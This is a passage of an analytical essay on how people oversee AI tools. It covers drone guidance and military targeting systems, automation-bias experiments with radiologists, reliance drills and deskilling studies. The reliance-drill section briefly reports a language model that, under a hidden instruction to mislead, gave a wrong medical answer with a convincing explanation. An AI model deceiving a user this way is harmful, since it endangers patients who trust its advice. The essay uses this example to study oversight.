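The gain also depends on how skilled the pilot is. If guidance raises the hit rate from 15% to 75%, a guided drone is cheaper per hit as long as it costs less than five times as much as an ordinary one. If a skilled pilot already hits 40% of the time, the guided drone has to cost less than about twice as much. Ukraine has to fill its units with the pilots it can train, so the larger gain may be more realistic for many units. Even a much smaller improvement than Bondar reports would make guided drones both easier to use and more effective than ordinary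 drones flown by the available pilots.

The evidence on training time is weaker. Terminal guidance should shorten training, because a beginner no longer has to master steering the final dive through jamming. But there seems to be no public comparison of how well pilots perform with and without it after the same hours of practice. Pilots also need training in the tasks that remain, which are navigating, finding a target and judging whether it is legitimate.

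Software that finds targets by itself does much worse. Matviyuk, of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged. Bondar's 70–80% is for steering toward a target that a person has already marked, which is much easier for a computer than finding a hidden one.

That division of labor protects against misidentification better than Patriot's did in 2003, because the drone pilot identifies the target. Patriot's software made the identification, and the crew had to notice if it was wrong. But once the drone's link fails, the pilot can't call off the attack if the tracker jumps to another vehicle or a bystander walks up to the target. An artillery crew can't call off a shell after firing it either, so using terminal guidance means losing a chance to abort that some other weapons never had.

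### Who can adopt these tools

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory suggests that cheap drones should spread widely because of their low price and many commercial parts. Requiring less operator skill should help them spread further. But a drone force also needs spare parts, repair shops and programmers who can respond when the enemy changes its jamming or camouflage.

Money can't easily make up for a slow organization. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) argues that the United States has enough technology but too few institutions that can adapt. He thinks scarcity has pushed US adversaries to make more lethal choices than well-funded Western procurement allows. He also treats Ukraine's wartime system of adoption as distinct, which is a reason to doubt that a peacetime army could get the same results by buying the same drones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also doubts that the US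 military can transform itself soon, especially where AI has to be built into physical machines.

A lack of skilled people can also limit what these systems achieve. A US officer who worked at the American embassy in North Macedonia in 2022 writes in Small Wars Journal that he saw strong demand for drones and AI software but almost no interest in investing in the people who would use them. He notes that Russia invaded Ukraine with sophisticated equipment that its soldiers and leaders lacked the competence to use well. This is one officer's impression, but the Army's failure to lengthen Patriot training is a similar case.

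Maven supports the theory more clearly. Probasco calls it perhaps more of an organizational feat than a technical one. It depended on officers who understood combat, AI and government contracting, and on a deputy secretary of defense who gave them money and protection. Palantir's contract for Maven has a ceiling of more than $1 billion. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources of data in 2024, and few other armies own comparable satellites and drones to supply such data.

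Maven has spread quickly inside the US military and to NATO allies, so ease of use probably matters once an organization has paid for everything else the system needs. It still needs specialists in the background. Claude was the first leading AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, admitted that it could not easily switch to another model. Data can also be a problem, even for a rich adopter. Government auditors found in April 2025 that restrictive data rules were still hampering the Pentagon's wider plan to connect its forces.

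Opponents can cause further errors by adapting. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a training exercise in which an AI system was watching hotel cameras for a role-player, who lowered his head, put on a simple disguise and left by a side exit. The system gave that camera a lower priority and promoted others. An analyst rewound the video only after another sensor suggested that the role-player had left, and recognized him by a slight unevenness in his walk. Catching the error took skill that the AI was supposed to make less necessary.

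### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay argue that AI makes people more important in war. In economics, when something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable, as cheap coffee raises the demand for milk. AI makes prediction cheap, where prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a picture is a tank. Prediction is useful only with good data and with judgment, which means deciding what matters and which mistakes are worth risking. Cheap prediction therefore makes data and judgment more valuable.

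This gives four combinations. The examples in the table are applications of their scheme to drones and the war in Iran.

| Data | Judgment | What Goldfarb and Lindsay expect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Clear | Automation works well | Steering a drone to a vehicle the pilot has marked |
| Poor | Clear | Premature automation, which is risky | Quickly striking buildings from an outdated list |
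| Good | Difficult | AI informs people, who decide | Choosing which known targets are worth striking |
| Poor | Difficult | People decide, with little help from AI | Guessing how Iran's leaders will respond |

They conclude that AI will make armies more complicated, because armies will need more people to manage data and make judgments. They also conclude that enemies will attack the data. Lindsay (2023) is also skeptical of predictions that war at machine speed will arrive soon.

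The war in Iran is reasonable evidence for their view of judgment, because faster targeting did not determine what the strikes should achieve. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that targeting systems generate as many valuable targets as possible but don't address whether more strikes lead to victory. By July, according to Axios, the head of Central Command was telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. The war was still going on in November.

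The evidence is weaker for Goldfarb and Lindsay's prediction that organizations will need more people. A cell of 20 people doing the work of 2,000 looks like substitution, unless the engineers, data managers and intelligence staff outside the cell outnumber the people it saved. Nobody has published that count. Goldfarb and Lindsay also wrote before ChatGPT, and today's models can draft plans and weigh options, which makes it harder to separate prediction from judgment. Their argument is strongest for choices about the aims of a war and how much risk to civilians is acceptable, because an elected government still has to answer for those choices even if a model advises on them.

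Probasco, who reported the saving of staff in 2024, examines in *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) how the military's growing use of more capable AI in operations and training could affect its decision-making and human judgment. Her earlier figures suggest one way that judgment could be lost. If a targeting cell shrinks from 2,000 people to 20, it has a hundredth as many junior posts in which officers can learn to recognize a bad target. Through this never-skilling, which would take years to show, the military could run short of senior people able to question the software, even if all 20 who remain are excellent.

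Writing in Asia Times, a researcher who led work on staffs that use AI agents is more optimistic about smaller teams, and expects officers to spend less time on slides and routine updates and more on asking "what if" questions, testing assumptions and role-playing the enemy. That might give a junior officer better practice than the clerical work it replaces, if Cukor's 97% is anywhere near right. Much depends on whether commanders use the saved time to think harder or to strike more targets with fewer people, the second of which is suggested by Army leaders' goal of 1,000 decisions an hour.

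Defense One found scant evidence that the Pentagon is taking steps to maintain users' skills or even monitoring how AI affects them. A former senior military official who had worked on bringing AI into combat suggested that the rush to deploy it might be the reason. He also said that about two weeks into a war, a military has worked through its prepared list of targets and commanders want new ones quickly. The people checking targets have the least time at that point.

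## Who catches the machine's errors: experiments on mammogram readers

After an accident such as the Tornado shootdown, we know that one crew missed one error, but not how many errors a better-trained crew would have caught. Experiments can measure how many errors people catch, because the researchers plant the errors themselves. Some of the most detailed experiments used radiologists reading mammograms. The results suggest that less experienced people catch fewer of a tool's mistakes, and that experts also miss many.

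### Wrong suggestions at three levels of experience

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category. BI-RADS is the standard scale for breast images, on which categories 1 and 2 mean benign and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

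The table groups the readers by experience and uses the averages from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). The last column is calculated by applying the two accuracy figures to the 40 test images.

| Readers | Average experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
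| 11 moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

Readers' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was wrong is roughly the share of its errors they caught. It slightly understates how many they noticed, because a reader who rejected a wrong category but chose another wrong one still counted as mistaken. The most experienced readers corrected more than twice as many errors as the least experienced, but still left more than half uncorrected.

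The last column shows that only the very experienced readers did about as well as the program alone. A reader who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time. The inexperienced readers did worse because they corrected only two or three of the 12 errors and replaced five or six of the 28 correct suggestions with wrong ones. An employer who counted the errors its staff caught, but not the correct answers they overruled, would have thought the inexperienced readers were helping.

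These percentages don't transfer directly to a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, points out that the program was wrong far more often than real systems are, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. The very experienced group had only five members. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how the same people would have done alone.

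A 2025 experiment on brain scans also found that inexperienced readers were the easiest to mislead. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms that did not exist. When the AI falsely marked a healthy scan, inexperienced readers rated it as unremarkable 23% of the time, down from 63% without the mark. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, but the experts did better than the mammography results would suggest.

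Even the least experienced mammogram readers had almost three years' practice on average. Neither experiment tested anyone like the clinic workers who learn to photograph retinas in four hours. If catch rates keep falling as experience decreases, such workers would catch very few of the machine's errors on a task like this.

### Why experts followed the suggestions

Dratsch had expected wrong suggestions to influence the less experienced readers but was surprised that they also affected the experts, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the experiment. He noted that reading screening mammograms is repetitive and highly standardized, which may make people more likely to go along with a machine. The readers also spent less time on each image as the experiment went on.

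Another likely reason is that radiologists are often unsure of the right category, and it makes sense to give weight to a second opinion when unsure. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell about equally in both cases. The experienced radiologists may therefore have treated the program much as they would a colleague who had been right ten times in a row.

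Showing readers where the software found something suspicious may not help much. The program in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment could display a heatmap of the image, but readers still followed its bad suggestions. Pesapane and colleagues also gave radiologists heatmaps and saw similar problems, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. They suggest that the radiologists misread the heatmaps, gave too much weight to the AI's stated confidence, or relied on rules of thumb when short of time. If stated confidence does sway readers too much, Dratsch's proposal to display it as a safeguard could backfire when the AI is wrong but reports high confidence. He also proposed teaching users how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their own decisions.

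### Cancers the software did not mark

Following a wrong suggestion is an error of commission. People also make errors of omission, failing to act because the machine didn't prompt them. In an eye-tracking experiment, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases on their own, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Sánchez reports that the median reader found 71% of these (ten cancers) without the AI and 39% (five or six) with it.

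These readers had the skill to find most of the cancers, so inexperience can't explain why they missed them the second time. A mammogram without marks seems to have reassured them. The AI could also prevent mistakes. In one published example, six of the ten readers marked a harmless area as suspicious when working alone, but only two did with the AI. The researchers had deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors, so the experiment shows how readers respond when the AI misses a cancer, not how many cancers a screening program would miss.

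A catch rate therefore depends on both whether people look for errors and whether they would recognize one. Training improves recognition, but it may do much less to make people look.

### Physicians and language models

A mark on a mammogram directs the reader to one small area, which takes seconds to inspect. A language model often gives a complete diagnosis in fluent prose, and checking it takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. Sánchez suggests that this difference explains why AI has improved doctors' results in trials of image reading but not in the one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis he found. He calls the explanation untested.

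In that trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those with ordinary reference sources, and the difference could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently missed much of the help the model could have provided. They may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial didn't measure the cause. GPT-4 is now an old model. A better one would give physicians more correct answers, but they would still have to learn when to accept them.

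Another randomized trial in Sánchez's review tested the opposite mistake. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. They worked through six cases and could choose to consult a language model. For half of them, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. These physicians reasoned less accurately than those who got the unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect the physicians from the model's errors.

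People may also follow advice they could have rejected. According to Defense One, researchers at the Wharton business school found in January 2026 that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results or applying their own judgment. Users relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". If this is common, operators let through some errors they have noticed, and more expertise would not stop those.

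An AI system can also make people more confident without making them look again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 experiment, asked trainees why they revised a reading after seeing AI output. Trainees who changed a mammogram's category gave mixed reasons, including that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

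### Constant and variable reliability

Psychologists had shown decades earlier that people monitor a machine badly when it always behaves the same way. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments with a flight simulation on a personal computer. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe what appears to be the first experiment in more detail.

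The 24 participants used a joystick to keep a target centered and moved fuel between tanks to keep the levels right, while software monitored four meters. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a meter's pointer shifted from its normal position. The software usually detected and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The researchers had told the participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it.

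For half of the participants, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some, and 9 of the 16 for the others. For the remaining participants, it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. At first, everyone detected the software's failures about equally well. After four blocks, people with the variable software were catching more than 80% of its failures, while the rate for people with the constant software stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the software stopped working altogether. People used to constant reliability then improved but did not catch up with the others.

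Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed opinion of a device early and stop questioning that opinion if the device keeps behaving the same way. Software whose performance varies prevents them from settling on an opinion.

The effect depended on how busy people were. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very well when watching the meters was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of later research, also finds that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for attention. It finds that both experts and novices are susceptible, and that practice alone does not eliminate complacency. An organization that uses a tool to give each employee more work therefore creates the conditions in which people monitor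 worst.

### Whether a less reliable tool keeps people alert

Some writers conclude that a less reliable tool can be safer. *A Citizen's Guide to Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by John Zerilli and colleagues, argues that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention to it, while a system that fails more often prompts them to watch it. Pfaff (2026) adopts this argument in *From Reliability to Fit*, a commentary for the US Army War College. If this is right, an organization that chooses a tool with more errors gets some protection in return.

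The operator's extra attention has to make up for the worse tool's extra errors, which is hard. Suppose a good tool errs once in 100 cases and its bored operator catches 20% of the errors, so 0.8 errors per 100 cases get through. The table shows how many errors the operator of a worse tool would have to catch to be equally safe.

| Errors per 100 cases | Catch rate needed to let through only 0.8 |
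|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 60% |
| 5 | 84% |
| 10 | 92% |

Parasuraman and colleagues' results don't support the argument in this form. Among people whose software had constant reliability, those with the worse version didn't catch a larger share of its failures than those with the better one. They faced seven failures per block instead of two, so they missed about three and a half times as many. The variable software made people more watchful, and the person and the software together corrected more faults than in the constant condition. But average reliability was about 72% in both conditions, so the improvement came from varying the reliability, and the experiment gives no reason to lower the average.

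Other research offers the argument more support. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, although they still detected fewer than when they did the whole task by hand. It also cites several studies in which highly reliable systems made complacency more likely. A less reliable tool may therefore lead people to catch a larger share of errors in some settings, but the table suggests that the increase often won't be large enough.

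The simulator also made errors unusually easy to see. A pointer moved away from the center of a dial, and a participant could learn to recognize this in minutes. A wrong BI-RADS category has no such sign, and a radiologist may not learn for months or years that a reading was wrong, so the error can hardly make the radiologist more cautious in the meantime. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, 30% of the suggestions in the test set were wrong, and most readers still followed most of them.

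Even trained staff can use a model for a long time without discovering how poorly it performs. The Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was in use at hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Sánchez writes that routine use had not revealed this because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge a model's performance across a whole population. Many clinicians may have learned to distrust the alerts, but that would not help them find the patients the model missed.

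The argument is weakest for unskilled operators. A less reliable eye-screening program would only give clinic workers more errors that they couldn't detect, however alert they were. The argument might hold for errors that anyone can recognize, if the operator has time to look.

### AI with trained readers in Sweden

The most favorable evidence for people and AI working together comes from the MASAI screening trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram and breast radiologists are scarce. The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to the normal procedure or to AI-supported screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

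The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. This reduced the number of readings by 44%, as Sánchez reports from an earlier analysis of the trial, while the number of cancers found rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women.

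The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Finding more cancers at screening would be less reassuring if the radiologists had also missed more. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. AusDoc describes this as a 12% reduction, but the plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it met that standard, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

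Gommers and colleagues also found that AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the normal procedure, and was equally good at clearing women who did not have cancer. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm.

These results are compatible with the experiments in which AI made readers miss cancers, most obviously because real errors are much rarer than planted ones. A reader who finds a third fewer of the cancers that the AI misses can still find more cancers in total if the AI misses few and points out many that she would have overlooked. The workflow also assigned the second radiologist to the cases where a second opinion was most likely to matter. Nobody planted errors in the trial, so it doesn't show how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes, only that any they missed did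 not outweigh the benefits.

In MASAI, a trained radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI mostly saved the time of a second one. The trial therefore supports using fewer experts, but a hospital that gave the same software to novices could not expect the same results.

### Planting errors on purpose

An organization that wants alert operators can plant errors in a good tool instead of buying a worse one. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), Hunter, Moulange and colleagues propose doing this regularly. In a reliance drill, the organization secretly alters the AI's advice and checks whether the user rejects it. Many companies already send their employees fake scam emails for a similar purpose.

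The organization first has to choose an error that matters but isn't too obvious. It then decides whether it can run the drill safely during real work or needs a training environment. Hunter and colleagues consider a training environment essential for something like the control of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the organization makes sure nobody acted on the false advice, tells the users what happened, and warns or retrains those who missed the error. A language model can produce the errors. GPT-4o Mini usually answered a question about a heart condition correctly, but with a hidden instruction to mislead the user, it gave a wrong answer and a convincing explanation.

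Measuring a catch rate this way requires many planted errors. In Hunter and colleagues' example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients, and one draft in every thousand contains a deliberate mistake. A doctor who sends 20 emails a day would meet about five such mistakes a year. If she caught two of them, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%. A hospital with 100 such doctors would have 500 results a year, enough to estimate their average catch rate to within about four percentage points. Drills at this rate therefore measure the performance of a whole arrangement much better than that of one person. The estimate also applies only to the kinds of error that the organization planted.

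Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. By that definition, an operator who could never have done the task can't be over-reliant, even if she catches none of the AI's errors. An organization with low-skill operators would have to record the errors they missed whether or not these counted as over-reliance, and test the operators without the tool to find out whether they didn't look or didn't understand. A warning might help an operator who didn't look, but one who didn't understand needs training or a more expert colleague.

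Drills could also make employees anxious about tricks, or lead them to reject good advice or switch to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. Retraining may not help much either, since the 44 physicians who took a 20-hour course still reasoned worse when the model's advice was wrong.

The mammography experiments are good evidence that planted errors can reveal a low catch rate, but there is much less evidence that drills raise it. Hunter and colleagues propose a trial in which about 150 medical students would answer questions alone, with AI, or with AI and one or two drills followed by feedback, but they report no results.

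The closest evidence comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, in which Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an automated system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, the system failed to raise an alarm for some of them, while the others only heard that it might fail. Those who had experienced the failures monitored the alarms better afterwards and made fewer errors of omission. But they checked the system's diagnoses no more carefully than the others and were just as likely to follow a wrong one.

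## What happens to skill when AI help is routine: colonoscopy and programming

The mammography experiments measured how many errors people catch in a single session, but an organization that adopts a tool depends on its staff for years. Over that time, experts may lose skills and newcomers may never gain them. Researchers have looked for the first effect mainly among doctors who perform colonoscopies, and for the second mainly among programmers and students. So far, the evidence that people learn less when they let AI do a task for them is stronger than the evidence that AI makes experts worse at their jobs.

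### Polish doctors before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor moves a camera through the large intestine and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems help by marking possible growths on the screen.

Four Polish centers began using such a system in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares the doctors' examinations without AI from about three months before the change with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average. Their detection rate without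 AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, still a lower rate than they had achieved without it before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomized trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because using it had already made the doctors worse at the unaided examinations used for comparison. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, replies that this explanation is hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in those trials had used AI before.

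The main objection to the study is that the patients also differed between the two periods. Those in the later period were slightly younger, and younger people have far fewer adenomas. But more of them were men, who have more adenomas than women, and the decline persisted after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex. Zhou thinks the patients probably differed in other ways too.

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, midway through the study. This let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. Their total workload may have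 risen by less than these figures suggest, because the study didn't count the screening examinations that had stopped. The study also has no data on withdrawal time (how long a doctor takes to bring the camera back out while looking for growths), which would help show whether the doctors were rushing.

The study's secondary outcomes also didn't clearly get worse. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06. This is only mildly reassuring, because the doctors found so few that a fall of almost half could have gone undetected.

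The decline was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women therefore account for about two-thirds of the overall decline, although they did only about a quarter of the examinations. Rates also fell most at the two centers where they were highest at the start. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

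Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that people with decades of experience could lose skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less over colonoscopy videos when AI was marking growths. A doctor who has stopped searching the edges of the screen could still recognize an adenoma there if they looked, and might need a reminder rather than retraining. Until the doctor starts looking there again, though, the patient is no better off than if the skill had been lost.

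### Later evidence from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics before they used AI, while they used it, and after the clinics took it away. (Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study.) The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. The table shows the share of these in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the polyp was.

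| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced (100–1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Adjusted for differences between patients, their results without AI were about the same at the end as at the beginning. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

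These results make a lasting loss as large as the Polish decline unlikely, but they do not rule out a smaller one. Within the study's margin of error, the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, and some found its sound signal disturbing. If they mostly ignored the AI, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

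An unchanged result may not be good news for the less experienced doctors, because by the last phase they had been in the study for about two years on average and might have been expected to improve with practice. The study had no similar group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether AI slowed their improvement. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest how both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss of skill may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. A hospital that plans to keep using AI would still have a problem, because its doctors would have weakened skills when the system failed.

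A Japanese study fits poorly with that explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) covers a hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, so it too was using both methods at once. The study compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who had already been finding adenomas in at least 25% of patients seemed to get better even without AI, while the others showed no clear change.

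Doctors could improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill. An editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results reassuring but notes that they come from one center, that the study included no beginners, and that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

A later letter to the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out a more worrying pattern in the Japanese data, where doctors without AI found more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. Alternatively, patients with more serious disease may have ended up in the rooms without AI despite the matching, which would also make the study weaker evidence about skill.

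The Polish study is still a reason to monitor how doctors perform without AI, but the later evidence is mostly against a lasting loss of skill. In his review of the medical literature, Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

Colonoscopy may also be a task in which skills are easier to keep. The AI only marks growths, so the doctor still moves the camera, inspects the intestine and decides what to remove. In Poland and Japan, doctors regularly practiced without it. Skills are more likely to fade when software does the whole task. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm whose staff had relied on automated software for years. When the firm had to work without it, the accountants found they had forgotten how to do routine tasks. This was only one firm, but its accountants were much more like Bainbridge's control-room operators than the doctors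 were.

### Engineers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study done at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how AI affects people who are learning a task on the job and have no skill in it yet to lose. They recruited 52 software engineers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that run several operations at once. Half could use an AI assistant, which could write the complete, correct code if asked. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs and then took a quiz without AI.

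The engineers with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance, though everyone in that group completed both programs and four people in the other group did not.

The largest gap was on debugging questions, which asked the engineers to find and explain errors in code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but a plausible reason for the gap is that the engineers with AI got less practice fixing errors. The typical engineer with AI ran into one error while programming, compared with three for the typical engineer without it. Some of the errors were possible only if the engineer had misunderstood how Trio worked, so fixing them taught the ideas that the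 quiz tested.

Not everyone who used AI learned less. From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six groups by how they worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
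| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts learned about as much as those without AI, but weren't much faster. The people who let AI write everything were the fastest, so an employer who measured only speed would have preferred them, but they scored 39%. People who copied the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it, so typing alone doesn't seem to teach much.

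The groups are far too small to rank. Engineer's Codex, a software-engineering newsletter, calls the scores interesting but "statistically meaningless", noting that the best group had only two members. People also chose how to use the AI, so the stronger or more curious engineers may have been more likely to ask for explanations. The table is therefore weak evidence that telling employees to ask more questions would raise their scores.

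Engineer's Codex also objects that the quiz left out writing code, the skill AI helps with most, and that the experiment measured what people remembered from a 35-minute tutorial rather than skill built up over months. Both objections are fair, but a person who supervises AI needs to read and debug code more than write it, so the quiz tested roughly the right skills for that job. Shen and Tamkin expect tools that do more of the work by themselves to harm learning more than their chat assistant did.

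Anthropic calls the participants mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. The people without AI scored higher at every level of experience. This suggests that never-skilling can affect even senior staff whenever their tools change and they have something new to learn.

An employer might respond by asking staff to learn without AI first, but some may use it anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the no-AI group used AI, and about 25% did so in the second pilot despite clearer instructions. The researchers then switched recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings to make sure people complied.

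### Other experiments on learning

Answers from AI can also make people less willing to try. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people recruited online, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had an AI assistant for most of the questions, then lost it without warning. Everyone got the same three final questions, and the table shows the results on those.

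| Experiment | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerated the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who got fewer than three of the early questions right, but a weak participant with AI could avoid exclusion by copying the AI's answers. The repeat experiment used a test taken before the AI was available, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

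The participants are very unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in ten minutes. About half of the gap in each experiment came from people skipping more questions, so lack of effort explains some of it. Correct answers earned them nothing extra, so they had little reason to keep trying. In the repeated experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final questions, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. The two groups had done about equally well before the AI was available, but they had chosen for themselves how to use it. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day.

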